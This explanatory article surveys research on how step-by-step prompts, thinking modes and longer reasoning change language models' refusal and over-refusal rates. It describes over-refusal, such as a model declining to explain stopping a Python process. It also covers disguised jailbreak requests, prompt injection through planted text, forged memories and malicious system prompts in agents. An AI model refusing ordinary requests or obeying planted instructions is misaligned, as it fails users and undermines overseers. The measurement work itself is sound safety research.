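# How reasoning, self-critique and persona prompts affect refusal in language models

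## Refusal, elicitation prompts and how harmful compliance is counted

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request or redirects it to something safe. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons, harassment and other harms, and to answer everything else. An elicitation prompt is wording or structure added to a request to improve a model's performance, such as an instruction to reason step by step or to answer as an expert. People devised these prompts for arithmetic, programming and writing, but they may also change how a model responds to harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether they make refusal more or less likely, and why.

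One account is that written reasoning can lead a model to comply, because it lets the model build a justification for an answer it would otherwise have withheld. Another is that reasoning helps the model notice harmful intent it would have missed in a hasty answer. A third is that the model has largely decided whether to refuse before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning follows from that decision.

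### How models come to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict how text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) names two common techniques for the safety part of this training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce responses that the second rates highly. If people prefer a polite refusal to a working phishing email, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model does much of the rating by comparing responses against a written list of principles.

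Both techniques adjust numerical weights rather than installing a rule. They make refusal more probable after some inputs and less probable after others, and the whole input affects that probability, including the text around the request. Researchers can therefore express a model's tendency to refuse as a rate. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, took several variants of each request and computed the fraction that a model refused. The paper classed a request as safe for that model if the fraction was below 20% and as harmful if it was above 80%, and many requests fell in between.

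Some of the tendency to refuse predates safety training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording. Without any refusal training, the model refused 56% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. Its training text contains documents with stock phrases such as "As an AI", so it presumably learned to refuse from the output of earlier chatbots.

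The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, also affects how often a model refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the system prompt while holding the requests fixed. The refusal rate was 20.8% under instructions that stressed refusal and 15.5% under the others. Both rates are low because most of the test items concerned conflicting instructions, not harm. The modest difference shows that even an outright instruction to refuse does not determine whether a model will do so.

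### Elicitation prompts

The best-known elicitation prompt is the step-by-step cue, "Let's think step by step." Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that this sentence alone could get a model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. The purpose was to improve answers to problems that take several steps. For example, if 834 students take music and make up two thirds of a school, a model given the cue and asked for the size of the school first writes that one third is 417, then multiplies by three to get 1,251.

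An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that much of the effect of the cue "Think step by step" comes from association rather than from the model understanding the advice. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a portion of Olmo's training text and trained the model on the result. With the instruction "Think duck duck goose", the model then scored 17% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 6% without the edit. The ordinary cue produced a score of 15%.

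Few-shot prompting places worked examples before the real task. For example, a prompt might show two customer complaints labeled "billing" and "delivery" before asking the model to label a third. This lets a user specify a task without retraining the model. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a given character, role or expert. A user might write "You are an experienced tax accountant" before a question about travel expenses. Users do this to set the vocabulary, depth and point of view of the answer.

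In a self-critique loop, a model drafts, criticises and rewrites its own answer. The standard version is Self-Refine, from *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The same model writes a draft from the request, then feedback based on the request and the draft, then a new version based on the request and all earlier drafts and feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times, or until the feedback indicates that the answer needs no more work. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 could replace it, and the rewrite uses the formula.

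The gains from Self-Refine depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, preference for the refined dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but the mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the critique step. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was that everything looked good. Self-Refine can fix only the faults that its critique step detects, and its feedback prompts cover speed, clarity or tone, so a check for dangerous content has to be added.

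The most elaborate form of elicitation is the scaffold, software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or passes text between several model calls. For example, if an assistant must find a price in a spreadsheet, look up an exchange rate and report the total, the scaffold opens the file, runs the search and returns each result to the model.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how much the choice of scaffold can change a model's measured capability. It compares five models, each run with three scaffolds, on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each question was attempted three times. The ReAct scaffold alternates between reasoning and tool use in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater gives planning, acting and reviewing progress to separate roles. Planner-then-executor writes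 a full plan first and carries it out in a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong. ReAct also came with a different set of tools, which may account for part of the gap. Not every model benefited. The best and worst scaffolds for GPT-5.5 were 6 points apart on the harder questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 22.6% on the easier ones under planner-then-executor, 23 points below its best. Still, even the 14-point figure shows that the same model can score markedly differently on the same questions when the software around it changes, and refusal rates might depend on that software just as much.

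### Prompted and trained reasoning

A model can write a chain of thought because a user asked for one or because its developers trained it to. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and they write a long chain of thought before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Their developers train them by having them attempt problems with checkable answers many times and reinforcing whatever they wrote before the correct answers. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns this reasoning on or off.

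Prompted and trained reasoning may be more alike than they sound. Wang and colleagues set the first two tokens (words or word fragments) of Olmo-3-7B's answers and changed nothing else. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%, and the largest change from that training was in how the answers began. The finding comes from small base models trained directly with reinforcement learning, without the many training stages of a commercial product, and the researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

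The difference between step-by-step prompts and reasoning models matters for refusal. A user can give a step-by-step prompt to a model whose developers never examined how it refuses while reasoning. The developers of a reasoning model can shape its reasoning, which can strengthen or weaken refusal. Results about step-by-step prompts are therefore weak evidence about reasoning models, and vice versa.

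### Two error rates

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts, disguised or not, that a model complies with. Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. In a common example of over-refusal, Llama-2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Its response was that it could not advise on harming any living being.

The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate are each of little use alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both failures in 21 open-weight models. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused far more harmless prompts (11.12%) but gave unsafe answers to only 0.30% of harmful ones.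 Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%.

Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of harmful compliance were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.03). This correlation doesn't show how the two rates change when a single model is given a different prompt. Models differ because they were trained differently, and some developers simply did a better job. A prompt leaves the training as it is, and it may well reduce refusals of harmless requests while increasing harmful compliance. The study also leaves out the commercial systems, for which developers publish their own rates.

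### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these possibilities. Psychologists developed it for observers who must report a faint signal against background noise. In the summary given by *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. Applied to refusal, the picture is that every prompt carries some amount of apparent harmfulness. Harmful prompts tend to carry more of it than harmless ones, the two groups overlap, and the model refuses whatever lies above its threshold. Two numbers describe such a model:

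d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

c = −½ × [z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) + z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The value of d′ is the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and a larger d′ means the model tells harmful from harmless more reliably. The value of c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the groups, and a higher c means the model refuses less often in both groups.

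Imagine a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. Someone adds a step-by-step cue, and refusals of harmful prompts fall to 80%. What has happened depends on the harmless prompts:

| Invented case | Refusals, harmful prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Cue, threshold shift only | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |
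| Cue, worse discrimination | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Cue, better discrimination | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |

In the second row, the model is just as good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones as before, and only its threshold has moved. In the last row, it has become better at telling them apart, but it also lets through twice as many harmful requests as it did without the cue. An experimenter who tested only harmful prompts would see the same ten-point fall in refusals in all three cases. A threshold shift is still a real drawback. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the model in the second row fails to refuse 100 more harmful requests, while it refuses 57 fewer harmless ones.

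The formulas don't work at refusal rates of 0% or 100%, where z has no finite value, so Gupta and Tanwisuth apply a standard correction that adds half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. A model that refuses all of 200 harmful prompts then gets a z of about 2.81, but one that refuses all of 15 gets only 1.86, so a small test set limits how high d′ can be. The formulas also assume that harmful and harmless prompts vary equally in how harmful they look. If harmful prompts vary more, moving the threshold will also change the calculated d′.

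Their own study offers early evidence, subject to those cautions. It crossed eight kinds of system prompt with three degrees of explicitness and tested 13 models. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. As the instructions grew more explicit, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Discrimination depended overwhelmingly on the model. The system prompts set safety priorities and did not ask for reasoning or a persona, so the result does not settle what elicitation prompts do. The samples for three frontier models were also tiny, at 28 to 30 requests each. Still, a claim that a prompt has made a model better at recognising harm needs evidence of a change in d′, and in this study such changes were small and inconsistent.

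### From non-refusal to harm

Both formulas count refusals, but a response that is not a refusal may still be harmless. The model may misread the request, repeat it, ask what the user means or produce something too vague to use. Harmful compliance means giving real help with a harmful request. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, counts a response as fulfilment if it contains content that directly assists with the request and as refusal if it does not, regardless of whether it opens with an apology, a warning or "Sure".

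Treating every response that isn't a refusal as harmful can greatly overstate harm. In the base-model study by Wang and colleagues, a classifier labelled refusal and harm separately. Among non-refusals to unsafe prompts, the share labelled harmful ranged from 0% to 89%, depending on how the answer opened. The 0% figure rests on only seven responses, and the harmful label also covered answers that merely began to comply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a set of 330 responses to disguised harmful requests from which the compilers had removed every explicit refusal. Human graders judged 73 of them (22%) successful, so counting all 330 as harmful would have overstated the harm more than fourfold.

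Most studies produce too many responses for people to read, so software grades them. The crudest method is keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any response without them as a successful attack. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give an example of this method failing. Asked for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent, a model instead wrote a warning to parents. The reply contained no stock phrase, so the matcher recorded a successful attack. Elicitation prompts make this error more likely, because an answer that begins with reasoning or in a persona's voice seldom opens with the usual apology, whether or not it goes on to refuse.

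Safety classifiers are smaller models that developers have trained to label text. Some detect toxic language, which is different from harmful compliance because a harmful answer can be neutral in tone and a rude one can be useless. Model judges are general language models that read the request and the response and decide whether the response helped. Xie, Qi and colleagues compared these methods with about 4,400 human labels, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 37, four safety classifiers scored between 36 and 61, and GPT-4o as a judge scored 79. Several language models that the researchers trained for this task scored between 81 and 84.

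Prompting the judges to reason step by step lowered agreement for five of the six models. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 79 to 75. Llama-3-8B's fell from 39 to −51 because it reacted to the unsafe instruction in its prompt and declined to give a verdict.

Even good judges disagree about borderline responses. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Their three judges were small models, and stronger ones may well agree better. They propose having a model reconstruct the request from the response alone, then testing the reconstruction against decoys. This cut the spread from 82 percentage points to 12 but missed some real successes. Structured grading seems to help in general. Mu tested several grading procedures with the same judge model, and the most accurate one breaks a request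 into sub-questions and scores each of them. A procedure that asks for a single overall verdict did much worse on the set of 330, where about a third of the successes it reported were not successes according to the human labels.

Judges disagree mostly about harmful compliance. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, two judges gave almost identical over-refusal rates (r = 0.99), but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge reported 0.11% harmful compliance and the other 1.12%. Human annotators also disagree. In the validation study for *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement) on which responses amounted to full compliance.

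An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the grader is named. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that changing the grader can even reverse which of two models looks safer. Comparisons under a single grader are more reliable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, automated graders agreed only moderately on individual answers but produced broadly similar trends over many answers. This gives some support to experiments that run the same prompts with and without reasoning, provided that the grader handles the longer answers as well as the short ones.

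## Tests that switch reasoning on: step-by-step cues and thinking modes

The most direct way to test how reasoning affects refusal is to give a model the same harmful requests with and without reasoning and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with step-by-step cues since 2022 and, more recently, with thinking modes. In one early model, the cue removed most refusals. In several later models, reasoning has made hardly any difference, and in others it has increased the share of unsafe answers by 2 to over 40 percentage points.

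### The 2022 experiment with GPT-3

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-001, 002 and 003). The last two share one underlying model, but OpenAI gave text-davinci-003 an improved round of reinforcement learning. The researchers had text-davinci-002 write 200 questions that openly ask for harmful advice, starting from examples such as "How do I bully someone?" Each model answered the questions with and without the cue "Let's think step by step". The researchers labelled each answer by hand as encouraging or discouraging the behaviour.

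Text-davinci-003 discouraged the behaviour in 78% of its answers without the cue and 25% with it. The older models barely changed, but they had little room to fall. Text-davinci-001 went from 19% to 18%, and text-davinci-002 from 19% to 15%. Since text-davinci-002 and 003 differ only in their reinforcement learning, that training had raised the share of discouraging answers by 59 points, and adding the five-word cue lowered it by 53.

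The cue's position may explain part of the collapse. It stood at the start of the answer, so the model was continuing a reply that had already begun without an apology. In the base-model study of Olmo described earlier, the share of harmful answers also depended heavily on how the answer opened. The GPT-3 experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of starting the answer with the cue.

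It also included no harmless questions, so the 53-point fall could be a threshold shift, a loss of discrimination or some of each.

In a second set of tests, Shaikh and colleagues turned three existing collections on stereotypes into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always some form of "unknown". One question asks whether it is more accurate that a helpful elderly clerk found an item quickly or that a helpful teenage clerk did. With the step-by-step cue, a model wrote that the sentence about the elderly clerk gave more specific information, and chose it. On average, the cue lowered the share of "unknown" answers by 8.8 percentage points. These tests are evidence that a model can invent grounds for an answer when it reasons. They aren't evidence that reasoning leads a model to help with something harmful, because choosing "unknown" isn't a refusal.

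The paper's conclusions about model size come only from the stereotype tests. In three models of increasing size with the same kind of instruction training, the cue lowered "unknown" answers on one collection by 6, 14 and 29 points. On another collection, it helped the two smaller models and hurt only the largest. Among Google's Flan models, the smallest did better with the cue and the larger ones generally did worse. Shaikh and colleagues did not vary model size on the harmful questions, so they don't show whether larger models lose more of their refusals when they reason.

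The paper also concludes that better instruction training generally reduces the damage. That holds for stereotypes, where text-davinci-003 gave slightly more "unknown" answers with the cue than without it. Adding an instruction to treat all groups equally also nearly cancelled the cue's effect in that model. On the harmful questions, the pattern was reversed, and the cue did the most damage to the best-trained model.

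The researchers also read a sample of cases in which text-davinci-002 gave a harmless reply without the cue and a harmful one with it. In 13% of the sampled answers to the harmful questions, the reasoning mentioned that the behaviour was harmful, but the model generally helped anyway. When the model complied both with and without the cue, its answer with the cue was more detailed.

### Step-by-step prompts in later chat models

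In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error by giving XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts to five small chat models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. One version of the prompt encouraged the model to respond directly, and the other asked it to reflect on the request step by step before answering. The second version is more than a bare step-by-step cue because it draws the model's attention to the request itself.

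The table gives their results, with the direct-prompt rate first and the reasoning-prompt rate second. The d′ values, which measure discrimination, are calculated from the published rates using the formula and correction given earlier.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 52% → 46% | 0% → 1% | 2.76 → 2.34 |
| Gemma-1-7B | 48% → 32% | 2% → 1% | 2.06 → 2.71 |
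| Llama-2-7B | 16% → 6% | 0% → 1% | 3.80 → 3.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% → 6% | 0% → 1% | 3.88 → 3.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% → 7% | 2% → 1% | 3.13 → 3.71 |

Over-refusal fell in every model, and harmful compliance stayed at 2% or below. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection helps models tell real harm from harmless look-alikes. The d′ values support this interpretation for two of the five models, but they are roughly flat for two others and lower for the smallest Gemma. The threshold c rises in all five, so every model became less inclined to refuse in general.

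Even that reading is uncertain, because XSTest has only 200 harmful prompts, so a change from 0% to 1% is a difference of two answers. The researchers also relied partly on keyword matching, which is unreliable for answers that begin with reasoning, though they added human checks. The experiment does show that reflection reduced over-refusal with little increase in answers to openly harmful requests, which these models almost never answered even without reflection.

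Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the step-by-step cue on its own. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones. The training responses to the harmful instructions took one of three forms: a stock refusal sentence, an explanation of what is wrong with the request, or the sentence followed by the explanation. Training each base model separately on each form produced 12 models, which they ran with and without "Let's think step by step" in front of the prompt.

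Compliance with harmful prompts changed by at most 3 points. Across the 12 models and two prompt sets, it fell in 11 comparisons, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 8. Compliance with harmless prompts that look harmful changed by between −8 and +5 points, again with no consistent direction.

The models' refusal training affected their answers far more than the cue did. Without a cue, the Llama model trained on explanations alone answered 71% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the one trained on a refusal sentence followed by an explanation answered 39%. Both complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions.

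The comparison is well controlled because the training is identical with and without the cue and the experiment covers both harmful and harmless prompts. But the cue may not have produced much reasoning. The models had learned to respond from fewer than 1,300 examples, and Kim and Kim report compliance rates for this test but not how much reasoning the models wrote.

Several differences could explain why the cue had a large effect on text-davinci-003 but little effect on these models. Kim and Kim put the cue before the request, where it doesn't determine how the answer begins. Their models had also learned to refuse from different data, and refused nearly all the harmful requests even without the cue. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, but the later result shows that a step-by-step cue doesn't reliably undo refusal.

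### Thinking on and off

A model may ignore a cue to reason step by step, but developers train models to reason at length whenever a thinking mode is on. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, with thinking mode on and off. They used 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that people or software have disguised to get past refusals. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 graded the answers.

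In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and of Pangu-Embedded-7B, a model from Huawei. They sent the 520 AdvBench instructions unchanged, then disguised in six known ways, and graded the answers with another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The table shows the share of answers that the classifiers marked unsafe in the two studies.

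| Harmful prompts | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised | Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| AdvBench, undisguised | Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| AdvBench, undisguised | Pangu-7B | 0.2% | 25.0% |
| AdvBench, disguised | Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 48.0% |
| AdvBench, disguised | Pangu-7B | 15.7% | 57.9% |

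Thinking made the results worse in every row. With 2,000 queries, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so even the smallest of the WildJailbreak increases is probably real. These three models don't show a trend with size. The largest has the largest gap, which Mao and colleagues stress, but the middle one has the smallest.

Thinking made little difference to how Qwen3-8B responded to open requests, but a large difference to how it responded to disguised ones. This may be because a disguise gives the model material to reason with, such as a supposed legitimate purpose. Mao and colleagues similarly suspect that thinking creates more opportunities to justify an unsafe answer. Another possible explanation is that the model had a wide safety margin on open requests, since it refused them so consistently without thinking.

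Pangu's result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. The share of safe answers to undisguised requests fell from 99.8% without thinking to 75.0% with it, yet the thinking version refused 86.2% of these requests. Both figures can be right only if the graders marked at least 11% of the responses as both a refusal and unsafe. The classifier may have been reacting to harmful material in the reasoning, or to responses that declined and then helped. Excluding refusals, harmful compliance with thinking on was at most 13.8%, a little over half of the 25% rated unsafe. That upper limit is still far above the 0.4% of requests that Pangu failed to refuse without thinking.

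Unsafe answers can also increase for reasons other than fewer refusals. If thinking helps the model understand and fulfil a convoluted request, harmful compliance rises even if the model is no more willing to comply. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a hint of this when they tested Qwen3-8B on disguised XSTest prompts. Turning thinking on reduced refusals by 8 points, from 42.8% to 34.5%, but increased unsafe answers by 15 points. Fewer refusals can therefore explain only about half of the increase, unless the classifier again marked some refusals as unsafe.

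Neither study shows how thinking affects over-refusal. Mao and colleagues used no harmless prompts in this comparison. Wang, Yang and colleagues used XSTest, which mixes harmless and harmful prompts, but they report a single refusal rate for the whole set, and only for disguised prompts. The table is therefore compatible with a threshold shift.

Even with the same weights, a model may have had different amounts of safety training in each mode. A developer might collect most of its refusal examples without reasoning, or reinforce reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. The model would then have had less practice at refusing with thinking on, and the gap would reflect that training history rather than an effect of reasoning in general. These comparisons can't separate these two explanations. For Pangu, the paper also lists the thinking and non-thinking versions as separate models, so they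 may differ in more than whether thinking is on.

### Worked examples with thinking on

Wang, Yang and colleagues, who were mainly interested in defences, reran the disguised AdvBench prompts with one of two protective system prompts. The first described the model as a safe and harmless assistant, and the second defined its task as giving safe responses. Both increased the share of safe answers, with thinking on or off. With the assistant description, Qwen3-8B answered safely 98.8% of the time without thinking and 90.8% with it, so the gap between the modes shrank from 24 points to 8. With the task definition, the rates were 93.1% and 77.4%.

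They then added three worked examples to each system prompt. These were either ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or harmful requests followed by a refusal. With thinking off, the effect on Qwen3-8B's safety ranged from a gain of 4.7 points to a loss of 10.7. With thinking on, all four combinations lowered safety, by 5 to 16 points. The largest drop, from 77.4% safe answers to 61.5%, came from adding the refusal examples to the task definition. This is strange, because the examples demonstrate the behaviour that the system prompt specifies.

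The effect doesn't seem to be limited to AdvBench. On four sets of prompts, adding ordinary examples to the assistant description lowered safety by 3.5 to 9.4 points with thinking on, and raised it by 0.5 to 2.0 points with thinking off. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning interferes with how examples normally reinforce the role described in the system prompt. It may also matter that the examples went straight to an answer, unlike the responses from which the model had learned to refuse in thinking mode.

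The finding comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested the examples only with a protective system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user adds a few worked examples to an ordinary request.

### Small open models and commercial ones

Most of these figures come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems and had different safety training. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models express refusal, tests two of the same Qwen3 models (8B and 32B) and two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. Switching reasoning on changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 points in each of the four.

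The wording of refusals sometimes changed more than their number. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave fewer bare refusals (8.9% instead of 18.3%) and more that cited ethical reasons (82.9% instead of 75.4%). Not all of the other models followed this pattern.

The small change in the two commercial models suggests that the large effects in Qwen3 and Pangu may not apply to frontier systems. But the same comparison found almost no change in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, where Mao and colleagues measured increases of 6 and 11 points. Model size and safety training can't explain that disagreement, because the models are the same. It might come from the choice of prompts or the outcome measured, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* counts refusals and Mao and colleagues counted unsafe content. Stable refusal rates would also fit with *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which reports that models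 often encode the safety decision early in their reasoning.

### Agents attacked from different directions

The effect of thinking varies even more when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ordered food, arranged in-store services and booked travel in a simulated environment. An attacker could target the agent through five channels: the user's request, text in the environment such as a product description, the agent's memory of past interactions, messages from its tools, and its system prompt.

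Here, unlike earlier, attack success means the share of tasks in which the agent broke a safety rule, for instance by paying from someone else's account. In many of these tasks the user asked for nothing harmful, and the agent had to notice and ignore an instruction that someone else planted.

The researchers could switch thinking fully on and off in four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. In every model and all three settings, attacks through the system prompt succeeded more often with thinking on. The largest increase was 42 points, for Qwen-Plus in travel booking. Thinking also made most attacks through tool messages more successful.

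For the other entry points, the effect depended on the model. False memories misled Claude Haiku 4.5 less often when it was thinking, by 8 points in each setting. Kimi-K2 became 2 to 16 points better at resisting malicious user requests. Qwen-Plus became worse at resisting both false memories and malicious user requests, and the malicious requests succeeded 14 to 30 points more often. For text planted in the environment, the changes were generally smaller and went in both directions.

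Each setting had about 50 tasks per entry point, so 2 points is roughly one task and the 8-point improvements are about four. Individual differences of that size mean little, but the system-prompt result is stronger because it has the same sign in all 12 combinations of model and setting. If thinking made no difference and the combinations were independent, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The grading is also more dependable than in the Qwen3 and Pangu comparisons, because two people checked every verdict of the model judge and corrected fewer than 5%.

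Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies a model's existing tendencies. In their view, agents trust system prompts and tool messages by default, and reasoning then produces a coherent justification for obeying them. Better instruction-following would produce the same figures and is less worrying. Developers train models to follow system prompts, and if thinking makes a model better at following instructions, the model will also carry out malicious ones more reliably. An agent that gets further with its task also has more chances to break a rule.

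The four models are closer to commercial practice than a 7-billion-parameter Pangu, but their results differ, so it would be unwise to generalise from any one of them. Each developer offers a thinking and a non-thinking variant of the same base model, though the two may again have had different safety training. The main results also include no over-refusal rate, so they don't show whether thinking made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at detecting forged memories or made it rely less on all its memories, including genuine ones.

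## Tests that lengthen reasoning or point it at intent

If reasoning exposes harmful intent, models should catch more of it when they reason for longer, and more still when they examine the purpose of a request. Longer reasoning has made models much better at obeying explicit rules under attack and at noticing harm that they have to infer, but it has barely changed how often they refuse openly harmful requests. Directing the reasoning at intent usually reduces harmful compliance but often increases over-refusal.

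### Longer reasoning in o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model spends on reasoning and is normally used to improve answers to hard problems. They didn't train the models against the attacks, and in the text experiments they used no special prompt to direct the extra reasoning at safety.

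Most of the tests used an artificial rule instead of a harmful request. The model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. When the attacker filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, more examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases the rate rose at first, apparently because a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. The researchers saw a similar decline when they planted instructions in a web page the model had to read, an attack known as prompt injection.

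These tests don't measure refusal, because the model still carries out the user's task while ignoring an intruder, and it can look up the rule in its prompt. Results on harmful requests were mixed. The researchers combined 60 such requests with 35 known disguises and scored the worst tenth of the responses. That score improved almost steadily with longer reasoning. But when an attacking model could rewrite the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

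Zaremba and colleagues attribute this exception to ambiguity. The rewriting typically removes the harmful purpose and leaves a general question with legitimate uses, for example about privacy online. Longer reasoning can't then recover that purpose from the request. The grader counts an informative answer as a success because it is relevant to the original request, even though OpenAI's policies may well permit it.

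The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
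| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level is clearly the weakest, but the bottom row probably makes the higher levels look stronger than they are. This is because every prompt tried at level 1 had already beaten a model that reasoned for longer, while those tried at level 5 had beaten one that reasoned for less. The test also included no harmless requests, so o1-preview may just have become more reluctant in general.

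The gains may depend on o1's training, in which it learned to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies (a method called deliberative alignment). Zaremba and colleagues credit longer reasoning only with helping a model apply rules it already knows to unfamiliar cases.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, software ended its reasoning and prompted it for an answer. If a model began to end its reasoning early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going.

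Longer reasoning again helped where the prompt contained an explicit rule. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping a secret key from an attacker rose from about 60% to 80%. However, refusal rates on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench barely changed. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every reasoning length tested.

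That flat line fits poorly with two of the three accounts. If reasoning led models to justify complying, 160 times as much of it should have produced fewer refusals, and if reasoning exposed harm, it should have produced more. The result fits better if the model decides early. It would also make sense if nothing in the requests was hidden, since the model would have little left to discover after the first hundred tokens. The experiment doesn't rule out opposite effects that cancel across requests, or an effect of the first hundred tokens.

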